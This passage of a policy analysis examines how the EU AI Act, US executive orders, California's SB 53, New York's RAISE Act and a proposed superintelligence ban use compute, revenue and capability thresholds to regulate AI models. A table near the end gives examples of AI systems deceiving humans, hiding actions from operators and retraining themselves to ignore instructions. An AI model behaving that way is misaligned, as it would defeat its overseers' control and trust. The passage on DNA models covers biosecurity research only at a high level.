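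The Commission chose language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason". Models can't use DNA sequences this way, though someone could argue that the sequences are text because they are strings of letters.

Whether Evo 2, the debatable row, counts as general-purpose depends on how finely one divides tasks. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and write new sequences for bacteria, plants or animals. A geneticist may count these as many distinct tasks, while an official may count them as one, modelling DNA. In a separate set of answers, the European Commission accepts that a single type of data can be enough for generality if that type is flexible enough. But its closest example is the weather model, which it excludes, so it would probably exclude Evo 2 as well.

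Evidence that these models could be dangerous is growing but limited. In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. The viruses can't infect people, and experts did the work. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues tested this precaution in 2025 by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting sequences from human viruses that it hadn't been trained on. It could also pick out coronavirus variants that evade immunity, but only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The precaution is therefore easy to weaken, though nobody in these experiments came close to designing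 a human pathogen.

Leaving Evo 2 out of the category makes sense for some of the duties, such as having a copyright policy, which matters little for DNA. But the Act applies its safety duties for systemic risk only to general-purpose models, and the Commission can't designate any other model as having systemic risk. If a future DNA model could design a dangerous human virus, its provider would have none of these duties, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health. The rules for AI systems wouldn't fill the gap either, because designing genomes isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

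The best defence of the Commission's approach is that a person without training in biology would get more help from a chatbot, which is covered, than from a DNA model. This is a good reason to put language models first, but a weaker one for leaving out DNA models altogether, since skilled people can also cause harm. A separate criterion for dangerous biological abilities, along the lines Schuett suggests, would cover these models without calling them general-purpose.

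### Products with several models, and agents

Many AI products combine several models, and a growing number are agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Suppose a company in Lyon sells an agent that reads e-mails, books travel and fills in forms, using a language model from an American lab and a transcription model from a university spin-off. The lab is the provider of a general-purpose model. The spin-off's model is too narrow to count as general-purpose because it only turns speech into text. The Lyon company is the provider of an AI system, and its duties depend on the system's uses.

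Small changes to the arrangement would change these roles. If the American lab sold the same agent itself, it would be the provider of both the model and the system. If the lab had clearly forbidden use of its model in the EU and the Lyon company used it anyway, the Commission would treat the Lyon company as the model's provider, and the company would have to document training it had no part in.

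The definition applies to each model separately, which matters when a product relies on several small ones. For example, a product might pass each request to one of three language models, for law, medicine or programming, each trained with 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Together, the models took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train and can handle a wide range of tasks. But none of them meets the indicative test, and a regulator would have trouble arguing that a model for medical questions is exceptionally general. The product might therefore contain no general-purpose model, even though customers would see one versatile assistant.

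Agents raise a further problem. A developer can give a model web search, let it run programs, or have several copies check each other's work. Burden and colleagues note that tools like these can dramatically extend what a model can do. But adding them uses no training compute and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it never makes the agent's developer a model provider, however capable the agent becomes. The original provider remains responsible for the model but may not know what others have attached to it.

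The agent's developer still has the duties of a system provider, but these depend on the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that this purpose can be hard to identify for agents and for systems built on general-purpose models. Draft guidance published by the Commission in May 2026 would resolve many such cases to the developer's disadvantage. According to Mayer Brown's summary, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. The Lyon company's agent could presumably sort job applications as well as e-mails. Unless the company excludes that use in its instructions and advertising, the agent would count as high-risk, and the full set of duties would apply from December 2027.

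## Training compute as a legal threshold

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Legislators wanted these rules to apply to the most capable models, but capability is hard to measure, and nobody can test a model before it is trained. They therefore used training compute as a proxy and set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

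### Why lawmakers use compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that compute is currently the best measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look. One reason is that it tracks capability. Language models trained with more compute get steadily better at predicting the next word, a regularity called a scaling law. However, according to a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compute helps predict a model's average score over many tasks but not its score on any one of them. A compute threshold can therefore pick out models that are strong in general, but not models that are unusually good at a particular task, such as writing malware.

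A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for months. Erben and colleagues think it can do so with high confidence in the two weeks before training. A regulator that relied on test results would have to wait until training ends, typically two to six months after it starts.

Outsiders can partly check a developer's training compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate the compute without seeing the model's design. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand rental records. The check is also less useful if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

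Finally, compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million.

### A presumption that providers can rebut

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

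A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The provider can include arguments that the model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines ask for evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission will accept only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures don't exempt a model, because the Commission considers that the risks still exist and that the provider has to keep managing them. The duties apply unless the Commission accepts the arguments, and until it informs the provider that it has.

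The presumption matches the definition less well over time, because the most advanced models improve every year while the threshold stays fixed. In 2023 the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 was plausibly among the most advanced. A similar model released today probably isn't, but its provider has to prove that. For a strong model below the threshold, such as one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission has to show that it is among the most advanced. In practice, the threshold mainly determines who has to prove how capable a model is.

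### The American thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler write that companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The order used compute to decide who had to report, and it contained no presumption about capability for companies to rebut.

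The order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2, the DNA model that probably falls outside the EU's general-purpose category, would have far exceeded that threshold, regardless of how its tasks were counted. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release.

Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the government would have had a list of the companies able to cross the main threshold. California and New York have since used the 10^26 figure in laws that also take account of a company's size.

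### Estimating a model's compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design, using the approximation given earlier of 6 × *N* × *D*. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* then counts only these active parameters. A developer can also start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the developer achieves, usually between 20% and 60%.

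The table applies both methods to two models from 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The companies reported the chip-hours themselves. Both used Nvidia chips with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. The 40% utilisation is an assumption.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
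| Estimate from the design (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Estimate from the hardware (FLOP) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Above 10^25? | No | Yes |

Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold. The hardware method can also produce an overestimate. The table's peak speed is for 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast. Doubling the peak speed while leaving utilisation at 40% would raise the estimate to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the amount of computation DeepSeek did would be the same.

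The two methods differ by roughly a fifth for these models. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require providers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which for DeepSeek-V3 is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission lets providers choose a method and accepts an error of up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. This matters only near the threshold, and neither model is close to it.

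DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took less than a tenth of the compute, yet DeepSeek reported better results on most benchmarks. Of the two, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities only in Llama 3.1 405B, the model with the weaker reported results. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek-V3 by decision, but it would have to gather the evidence itself.

Developers rarely publish the figures needed for similar calculations on the leading models of 2026. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued, the largest training runs of 2026 would use 16 to 25 times as much compute as Llama's, or about 6 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if this extrapolation is ten times too high, these models would still be well above the EU's threshold.

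### What "cumulative" has to include

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. According to a recital, this covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long initial run on a large amount of general data.

The exact meaning of "cumulative" made little difference when pre-training took nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one later stage of Llama's training, in which it learned from example answers, added only about 1% to the compute. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count pre-training alone, partly because such amounts were small. That reason became weaker within a year, when DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training.

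Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly changes the model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. The European Commission takes a broader approach, under which providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
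|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Doesn't count if other models could use the data | Counts, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
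| Building one model from several existing ones that work as its "experts" | Only the largest counts | All count |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Running the model after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Synthetic data is material that a model generates for training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. Another model, with 400 billion active parameters, wrote 1.5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth as training data. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing the text took 2 × 400 billion × 1.5 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines count all of this compute, including what was used for the discarded text, so the total is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Counting only the compute for the text the developer kept would reduce the total to 9.1 × 10^24. Publishing the data would also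 bring the total below the threshold, since the Commission exempts public synthetic data on the grounds that providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public material.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because such data resembles a dataset that a developer could buy or reuse. They admit that this conflicts with the recital, which names synthetic data generation. The Commission's rule follows the law more closely, but it treats two identical models differently if one developer generated its data and the other downloaded it.

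In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so the attempts can take far more computation than the learning. An extreme case is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the attempts too, because the attempts depend on the model's abilities at the time and would be of little use for training another model.

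For distillation, both approaches leave out the compute used to train the teacher, because it is hard to divide fairly among students. If a student model is trained with 10^24 FLOP on the answers of a teacher trained with 10^26, its total is therefore 10^24 FLOP plus whatever compute was used to generate the answers. If a thousand students learned from one teacher, counting all of the teacher's training toward each of them would put even the weakest student above the threshold.

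The two approaches differ most over models built from other models. If a developer combines five models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined model's compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's guidelines and 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the proposal by Erben and colleagues. They reason that combining models mostly combines existing abilities. They also concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, though they had seen no evidence of this.

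The total excludes computation at the time of use because it comes after deployment. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 50 times as many operations and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. A developer or customer can therefore improve the results by allowing longer reasoning, without changing the model's legal status.

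### How many models will exceed the threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various training compute thresholds. They expected total compute used for AI to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided this compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

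| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

By these medians, raising the threshold tenfold would give a regulator about two more years before a similar number of models exceeded it, because the number above 10^26 at the end of 2028 is close to the number above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

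Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% ranges. The check is less convincing because they had used data from the same years to set the method up. The ranges also don't allow for models missing from the database they used, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, the EU's rules won't apply to every model in the forecast, since some are too narrow to be general-purpose and some developers won't offer theirs in Europe. Erben and colleagues' projections for 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007.

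Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that instead moves with the largest training run, covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the 90% ranges stretch from 6 to 35. Under the fixed threshold of 10^25, the medians imply about 48 new models in 2028.

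A stable number of covered models would help a regulator plan its staffing, but the moving threshold would make it harder for a provider to plan its training. Suppose the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and a company starts training a model with 8 × 10^25. If a competitor then completes a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the company's model is no longer covered, although nothing about it has changed. The company could not have predicted this, because developers keep their training plans secret. Erben and colleagues add that leading developers could influence such a threshold by choosing what to disclose and when.

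### Whether to raise or lower it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator can examine only a limited number thoroughly. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold annually, so the largest runs would roughly double in size between reviews.

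But developers also learn to get the same results with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If it stays the same, the models just below it become more capable every year. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP and assumes that the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given level of ability halves each year (an invented rate).

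| Purpose of the threshold | Direction | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find the most advanced models | Up | 1.6 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| To cover every model with a given level of ability | Down | 2.5 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered |

Erben and colleagues choose the first purpose. They expect new dangers to appear first in the most advanced models, so a regulator that studies those models will learn what is coming. By the time cheaper models have the same abilities, society may have adapted, for instance by using AI to find and repair the software flaws that AI can exploit. If a smaller model is still dangerous, they would have the Commission use its power to designate it.

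This choice fits the Act's definition, which refers to the most advanced models rather than to a fixed level of ability. It is less convincing as a way to limit harm. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be no less dangerous after five better models had come out. Society may adapt to some abilities much more slowly than developers make them cheaper. Designation also requires the Commission to notice each dangerous model among a growing number of models.

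The recommended figure of 10^26 FLOP would also soon cover more than the target of 20 models. By Kumar and Manning's medians, 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026. If the target refers to new models each year, the 17 added in 2026 are within it, but the 23 added in 2027 are too many. The proposal therefore needs its twice-yearly reviews, because any fixed number will be out of date within a year or two.

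Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $7 million today would cost about $1.6 million in five years. A threshold meant for a few rich companies would then apply to many smaller ones. Heim and Koessler give this as one reason to raise the threshold.

### The supercomputer precedent

The American government has regulated computers by their speed before. During the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to many countries. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1994 they raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996, companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence.

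Ordinary business computers kept catching up with the limit. The Clinton administration announced an increase to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, two more in 2000 and another to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later President Bush raised the limit to 190,000. By then it had grown 27-fold in six years, or about 73% a year. To keep pace with the recent growth in AI training compute, a threshold would have to rise by the same factor in little more than two years.

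The procedure for raising the threshold lagged behind even this slower pace. Under a 1997 law, the president had to give Congress 180 days' notice of some increases, by which time faster machines were on sale. Raising the threshold also could not stop buyers from linking many permitted computers into a powerful cluster, which was partly why Congress's audit agency concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective. The EU's threshold has a similar weakness because it applies to each model separately, even if a product combines several.

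The export limits on computers are a precedent for updating a compute threshold often, but they don't show that raising it is safe. Officials raised those limits largely because the computers had become too common to control, not because they had found that faster ones were useless to foreign weapons designers. An AI regulator that raises its threshold because too many models exceed it is likewise responding to its workload, and it still has to find out whether the newly exempt models are harmless.

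### The EU's threshold in 2026

The EU can update its threshold fairly quickly, because the Commission can amend it through a delegated act, without a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms could justify a lower threshold, because smaller training runs can then produce more capable models, while better hardware could justify a higher one, because larger runs become affordable.

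Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that, as of July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states in September on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. No change appears to have followed, so the threshold was probably still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

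The Commission may have had good reasons to wait before raising the threshold. Companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply, and raising it would release some models from safety duties just as the Commission gained the power to enforce them. But until the threshold rises, every provider with a model above it has to comply or argue for an exception, and the Commission has to assess each argument.

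### Whether compute is the right measure at all

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were a poor way to govern AI. She pointed out that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that better data and training techniques can matter more than compute, and that nobody had given a scientific justification for 10^25 or 10^26. She also expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete quickly.

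Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a crude proxy for risk, and argue that regulators should use it as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, including capability tests, and the results would determine which safety measures it needs. If the model proved harmless, the mistake would have led to some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger, but regulators can't have these before training, and an initial filter has to be inexpensive and available early.

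Heim and Koessler also defend the link between compute and capability. A developer that uses less compute with the same design and training method will generally get a weaker model. This is compatible with Hooker's examples, which compare models with different designs or from different years. But a legal threshold has to apply to all of these models. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold.

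Erben and colleagues, who include Heim and so are not independent, reply to Hooker point by point. They answer the charge of arbitrariness by proposing to cover a set number of top models. This justifies the threshold by how many models a regulator can examine, which is weak evidence of how many are dangerous. On data quality, they suggest adjusting the threshold. That would help if all developers improved their data at a similar pace, but not if one developer made a discovery that the others lacked.

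Treating the compute threshold as an initial filter answers the complaint about over-inclusion well. That description fits the American order especially closely, because companies above its threshold mainly had to report. It fits the AI Act less well, since a provider above 10^25 FLOP has the full set of duties unless the Commission accepts its arguments. The filter does much less about under-inclusion. Tests can clear a harmless model that the threshold selected, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested unless its developer volunteers or the Commission already has some reason to suspect it.

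## Triggers based on capability or on the size of the company

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train. Lawmakers could instead let officials select models one at a time, regulate companies above a certain size, or regulate models that have a specified dangerous ability. Compute may well be the best compromise, as Erben and colleagues conclude, but some alternatives are better in one respect. Outsiders can check a company's revenue more easily than its training compute, and a hacking test is better evidence of a model's hacking skill than the number of operations used to train it.

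### Designation by the European Commission

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the 10^25 presumption. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | When someone can know it | Who has the information |
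|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Before training | The provider |
| Quality or size of the training data | Before training | The provider |
| Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | Before training | The provider and partly its cloud company |
| Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | Before training | The provider, and anyone after release |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | After training | Anyone with enough access to test the model |
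| Reach in the EU market | After release | The provider |
| Number of registered end-users | After release | The provider |

The only number in the annex is a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission presumes that a model available to at least that many has a high impact on the EU market. Reach is relevant because a fault in a popular model affects more people, but it's a poor guide to what a model can do. The threshold also counts only registered users, and a model may have none even if a lab publishes its parameters and a million people download them.

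The mention of biological sequences suggests that the drafters were thinking of models that work with DNA, though a model like Evo 2 would first have to count as general-purpose.

The annex doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria. Besides the study by Erben and colleagues, the Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned separate studies of capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks and reach, and its editors acknowledge that there is no clear scientific consensus on these questions yet. In Kaplow's terms, designation is a standard. It can cover a model that no legislator anticipated, but a provider can't be sure in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

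The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model this way by December 2026. It gained its enforcement powers only in August, and the leading models exceed 10^25 FLOP anyway. The power matters for the much larger number of models below that threshold, but officials have to find the ones that warrant designation. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 such models come out in a year, five of them are dangerous, and officials have time to examine 20. If they choose at random, they will find an average of 0.5 dangerous models (20/200 × 5). If a quick benchmark test narrows the choice to 40 models that include all five, they will find an average of 2.5. A power to designate is therefore of little use without some routine testing of models that the law doesn't yet cover.

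### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines compute with company size. A company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

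The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, originally measured a developer's size by spending. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train their most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and amendments in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

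The table applies both measures to invented companies. It uses Erben and colleagues' estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $210 million.

| Company | Largest model it trained (FLOP) | Revenue last year | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | All duties | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 3 × 10^26 | $20 million | Lighter duties | Covered |
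| Lab with efficient methods | 6 × 10^25 | $4 billion | None | Not covered |
| Bank that uses the established lab's model | None | $50 billion | None | Not covered |

A start-up can have enough money to pay for a very large training run while having almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Spending on training is a better measure than revenue of what a company can build, but revenue better measures whether it can afford lawyers and safety staff.

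Revenue has practical advantages. Accountants already calculate it, outsiders can often check it, and a company knows by January whether it is above the threshold for the year. However, a start-up that grows from $100 million to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until 2028, and it may have released several models by then.

The revenue threshold also doesn't correct the main weakness of the compute threshold. Under SB 53, a company's revenue matters only if the company exceeds the compute threshold, so the efficient lab in the table has no duties, however capable its model is. Adding a revenue condition can make a law less over-inclusive, but it can't extend the law to models that the compute threshold misses.

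California's legislators expected their definitions to become outdated, so from 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider how early and how easily a company can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this. These considerations favour triggers based on compute and revenue over capability tests, which give results late and require access to the model.

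The department can only recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold itself. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill for a federal testing programme, also initially sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, but would let the responsible cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule. That definition could leave out compute altogether.

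### The case for regulating companies

Under SB 53, a company's status still depends on a particular model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that laws on the most advanced AI should instead focus on the company. They think much of the danger comes from a developer's conduct across all its work, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them before release. A law that applies to the company can cover this conduct without requiring a decision about whether an update is a new model or how to count the compute used to make it.

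One proposed trigger is annual spending on AI research and development. It would cover start-ups without revenue and probably labs with efficient methods. But it would make coverage depend on the accounting differences that Robert Anthony found in the 1950s. If a law applied to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D, a company might spend $1.15 billion by one method of accounting but only $920 million by another, for instance if it follows the Frascati Manual and leaves out software that its programmers build with existing tools. A legislator could reduce the problem by counting all spending on computation and technical staff, whatever the company calls it.

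Banking regulators have long relied on company size, with mixed results. In 2018 the US Congress raised the threshold at which stricter rules automatically apply to a bank from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, escaped the strictest requirements and failed the following March. The Federal Reserve's review put much of the blame on the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, but also found that the lighter rules had impeded supervision. The failure is a warning about Article 51 as well as about size thresholds, because officials had the power to treat a bank below the automatic threshold more strictly and didn't fully use it.

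A company-based rule works best if only rich companies can build dangerous models. That is roughly true of the most advanced models when they first appear. It stops being true as costs fall, and a small team can also make a dangerous model by modifying one that somebody else has published. Such a rule can therefore govern how the leading developers behave, but not what other people do with a model after its parameters are public.

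### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make capability a trigger in American criminal law. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

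The bill has separate triggers for superintelligence, "advanced AI" and precursor traits. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first two, and the libertarian magazine Reason describes the third.

| Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A permanent ban on building or deploying it |
| Any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | A ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying the system, even inside a company |
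| Training with 10^25 operations or more ("advanced AI") | A pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter |

A system counts as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used "match or exceed" and included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

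The difference between matching and exceeding human performance could have mattered immediately. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. People generally use that term for AI that equals human reasoning. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have quoted Brockman as evidence that Astra was illegal. The later wording allows AI that only equals people, unless another part of the bill covers it.

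Sanders and Casar don't specify in their summary which humans they mean. Suppose a model outperforms an average adult on 70 of 100 tasks and the best specialist on 15. It exceeds human performance in "most" tasks if the standard is the average adult, but falls far short if the standard is the best specialist. The result also depends on who draws up the list of tasks, since a list with more office work and less plumbing would favour the model.

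The other part of the definition is closer to what worries the sponsors, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar liken their maximum penalty of 20 years in prison to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium long before there is a bomb. The precursor traits are meant to give a similar early sign for AI.

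### Traits that existing systems may have

Reason reports that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and that another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Each trait could describe something fairly ordinary or something alarming.

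| Trait | An ordinary example | An alarming example |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Writing code for an experiment that a person designed | Running a research programme without people |
| Hacking | Finding a flaw in a practice program | Breaking into a hospital's network |
| Helping to design weapons | Explaining textbook chemistry | Guiding a novice to a working nerve agent |
| Deceiving humans | Bluffing at cards | Hiding its actions from its operators |
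| Modifying its own functions | Saving notes that change how it does the next task | Retraining itself to ignore instructions |

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players partly by bluffing. Training it would have cost about $150 in rented computing. If the trait in the bill is as broad as Roll Call's short description, possessing Pluribus would be a crime. Courts would probably avoid that result, perhaps by relying on the general definition of a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. But that phrase hardly narrows the definition, because almost any advance in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence.

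In the article for Reason, published in November 2026, Del Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

1. The bill bans any system that displays even one of the six traits.
2. The traits include automating AI research and hacking into computers.
3. The sponsors stated in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.
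4. Therefore, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would ban today's models.

The argument is valid, and the sponsors can't easily deny the third step because they wrote it. They could reply that press releases are worded more loosely than statutes, and that a court would not find that a system "automates" research just because it gives some help. That reading would exclude the models but leave developers guessing how much help is too much. Schlangen adds that the penalties extend to reckless violations. A developer usually learns what a model can do after training it, so a company could risk prosecution by starting a training run that it knew might produce one of the traits.

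Sanders and Casar might also accept the conclusion. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build even more advanced products is irresponsible. Casar rejected voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said is "not how this works in any other industry". Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Someone who believes the next few models could be catastrophic would consider covering too many systems a minor drawback.

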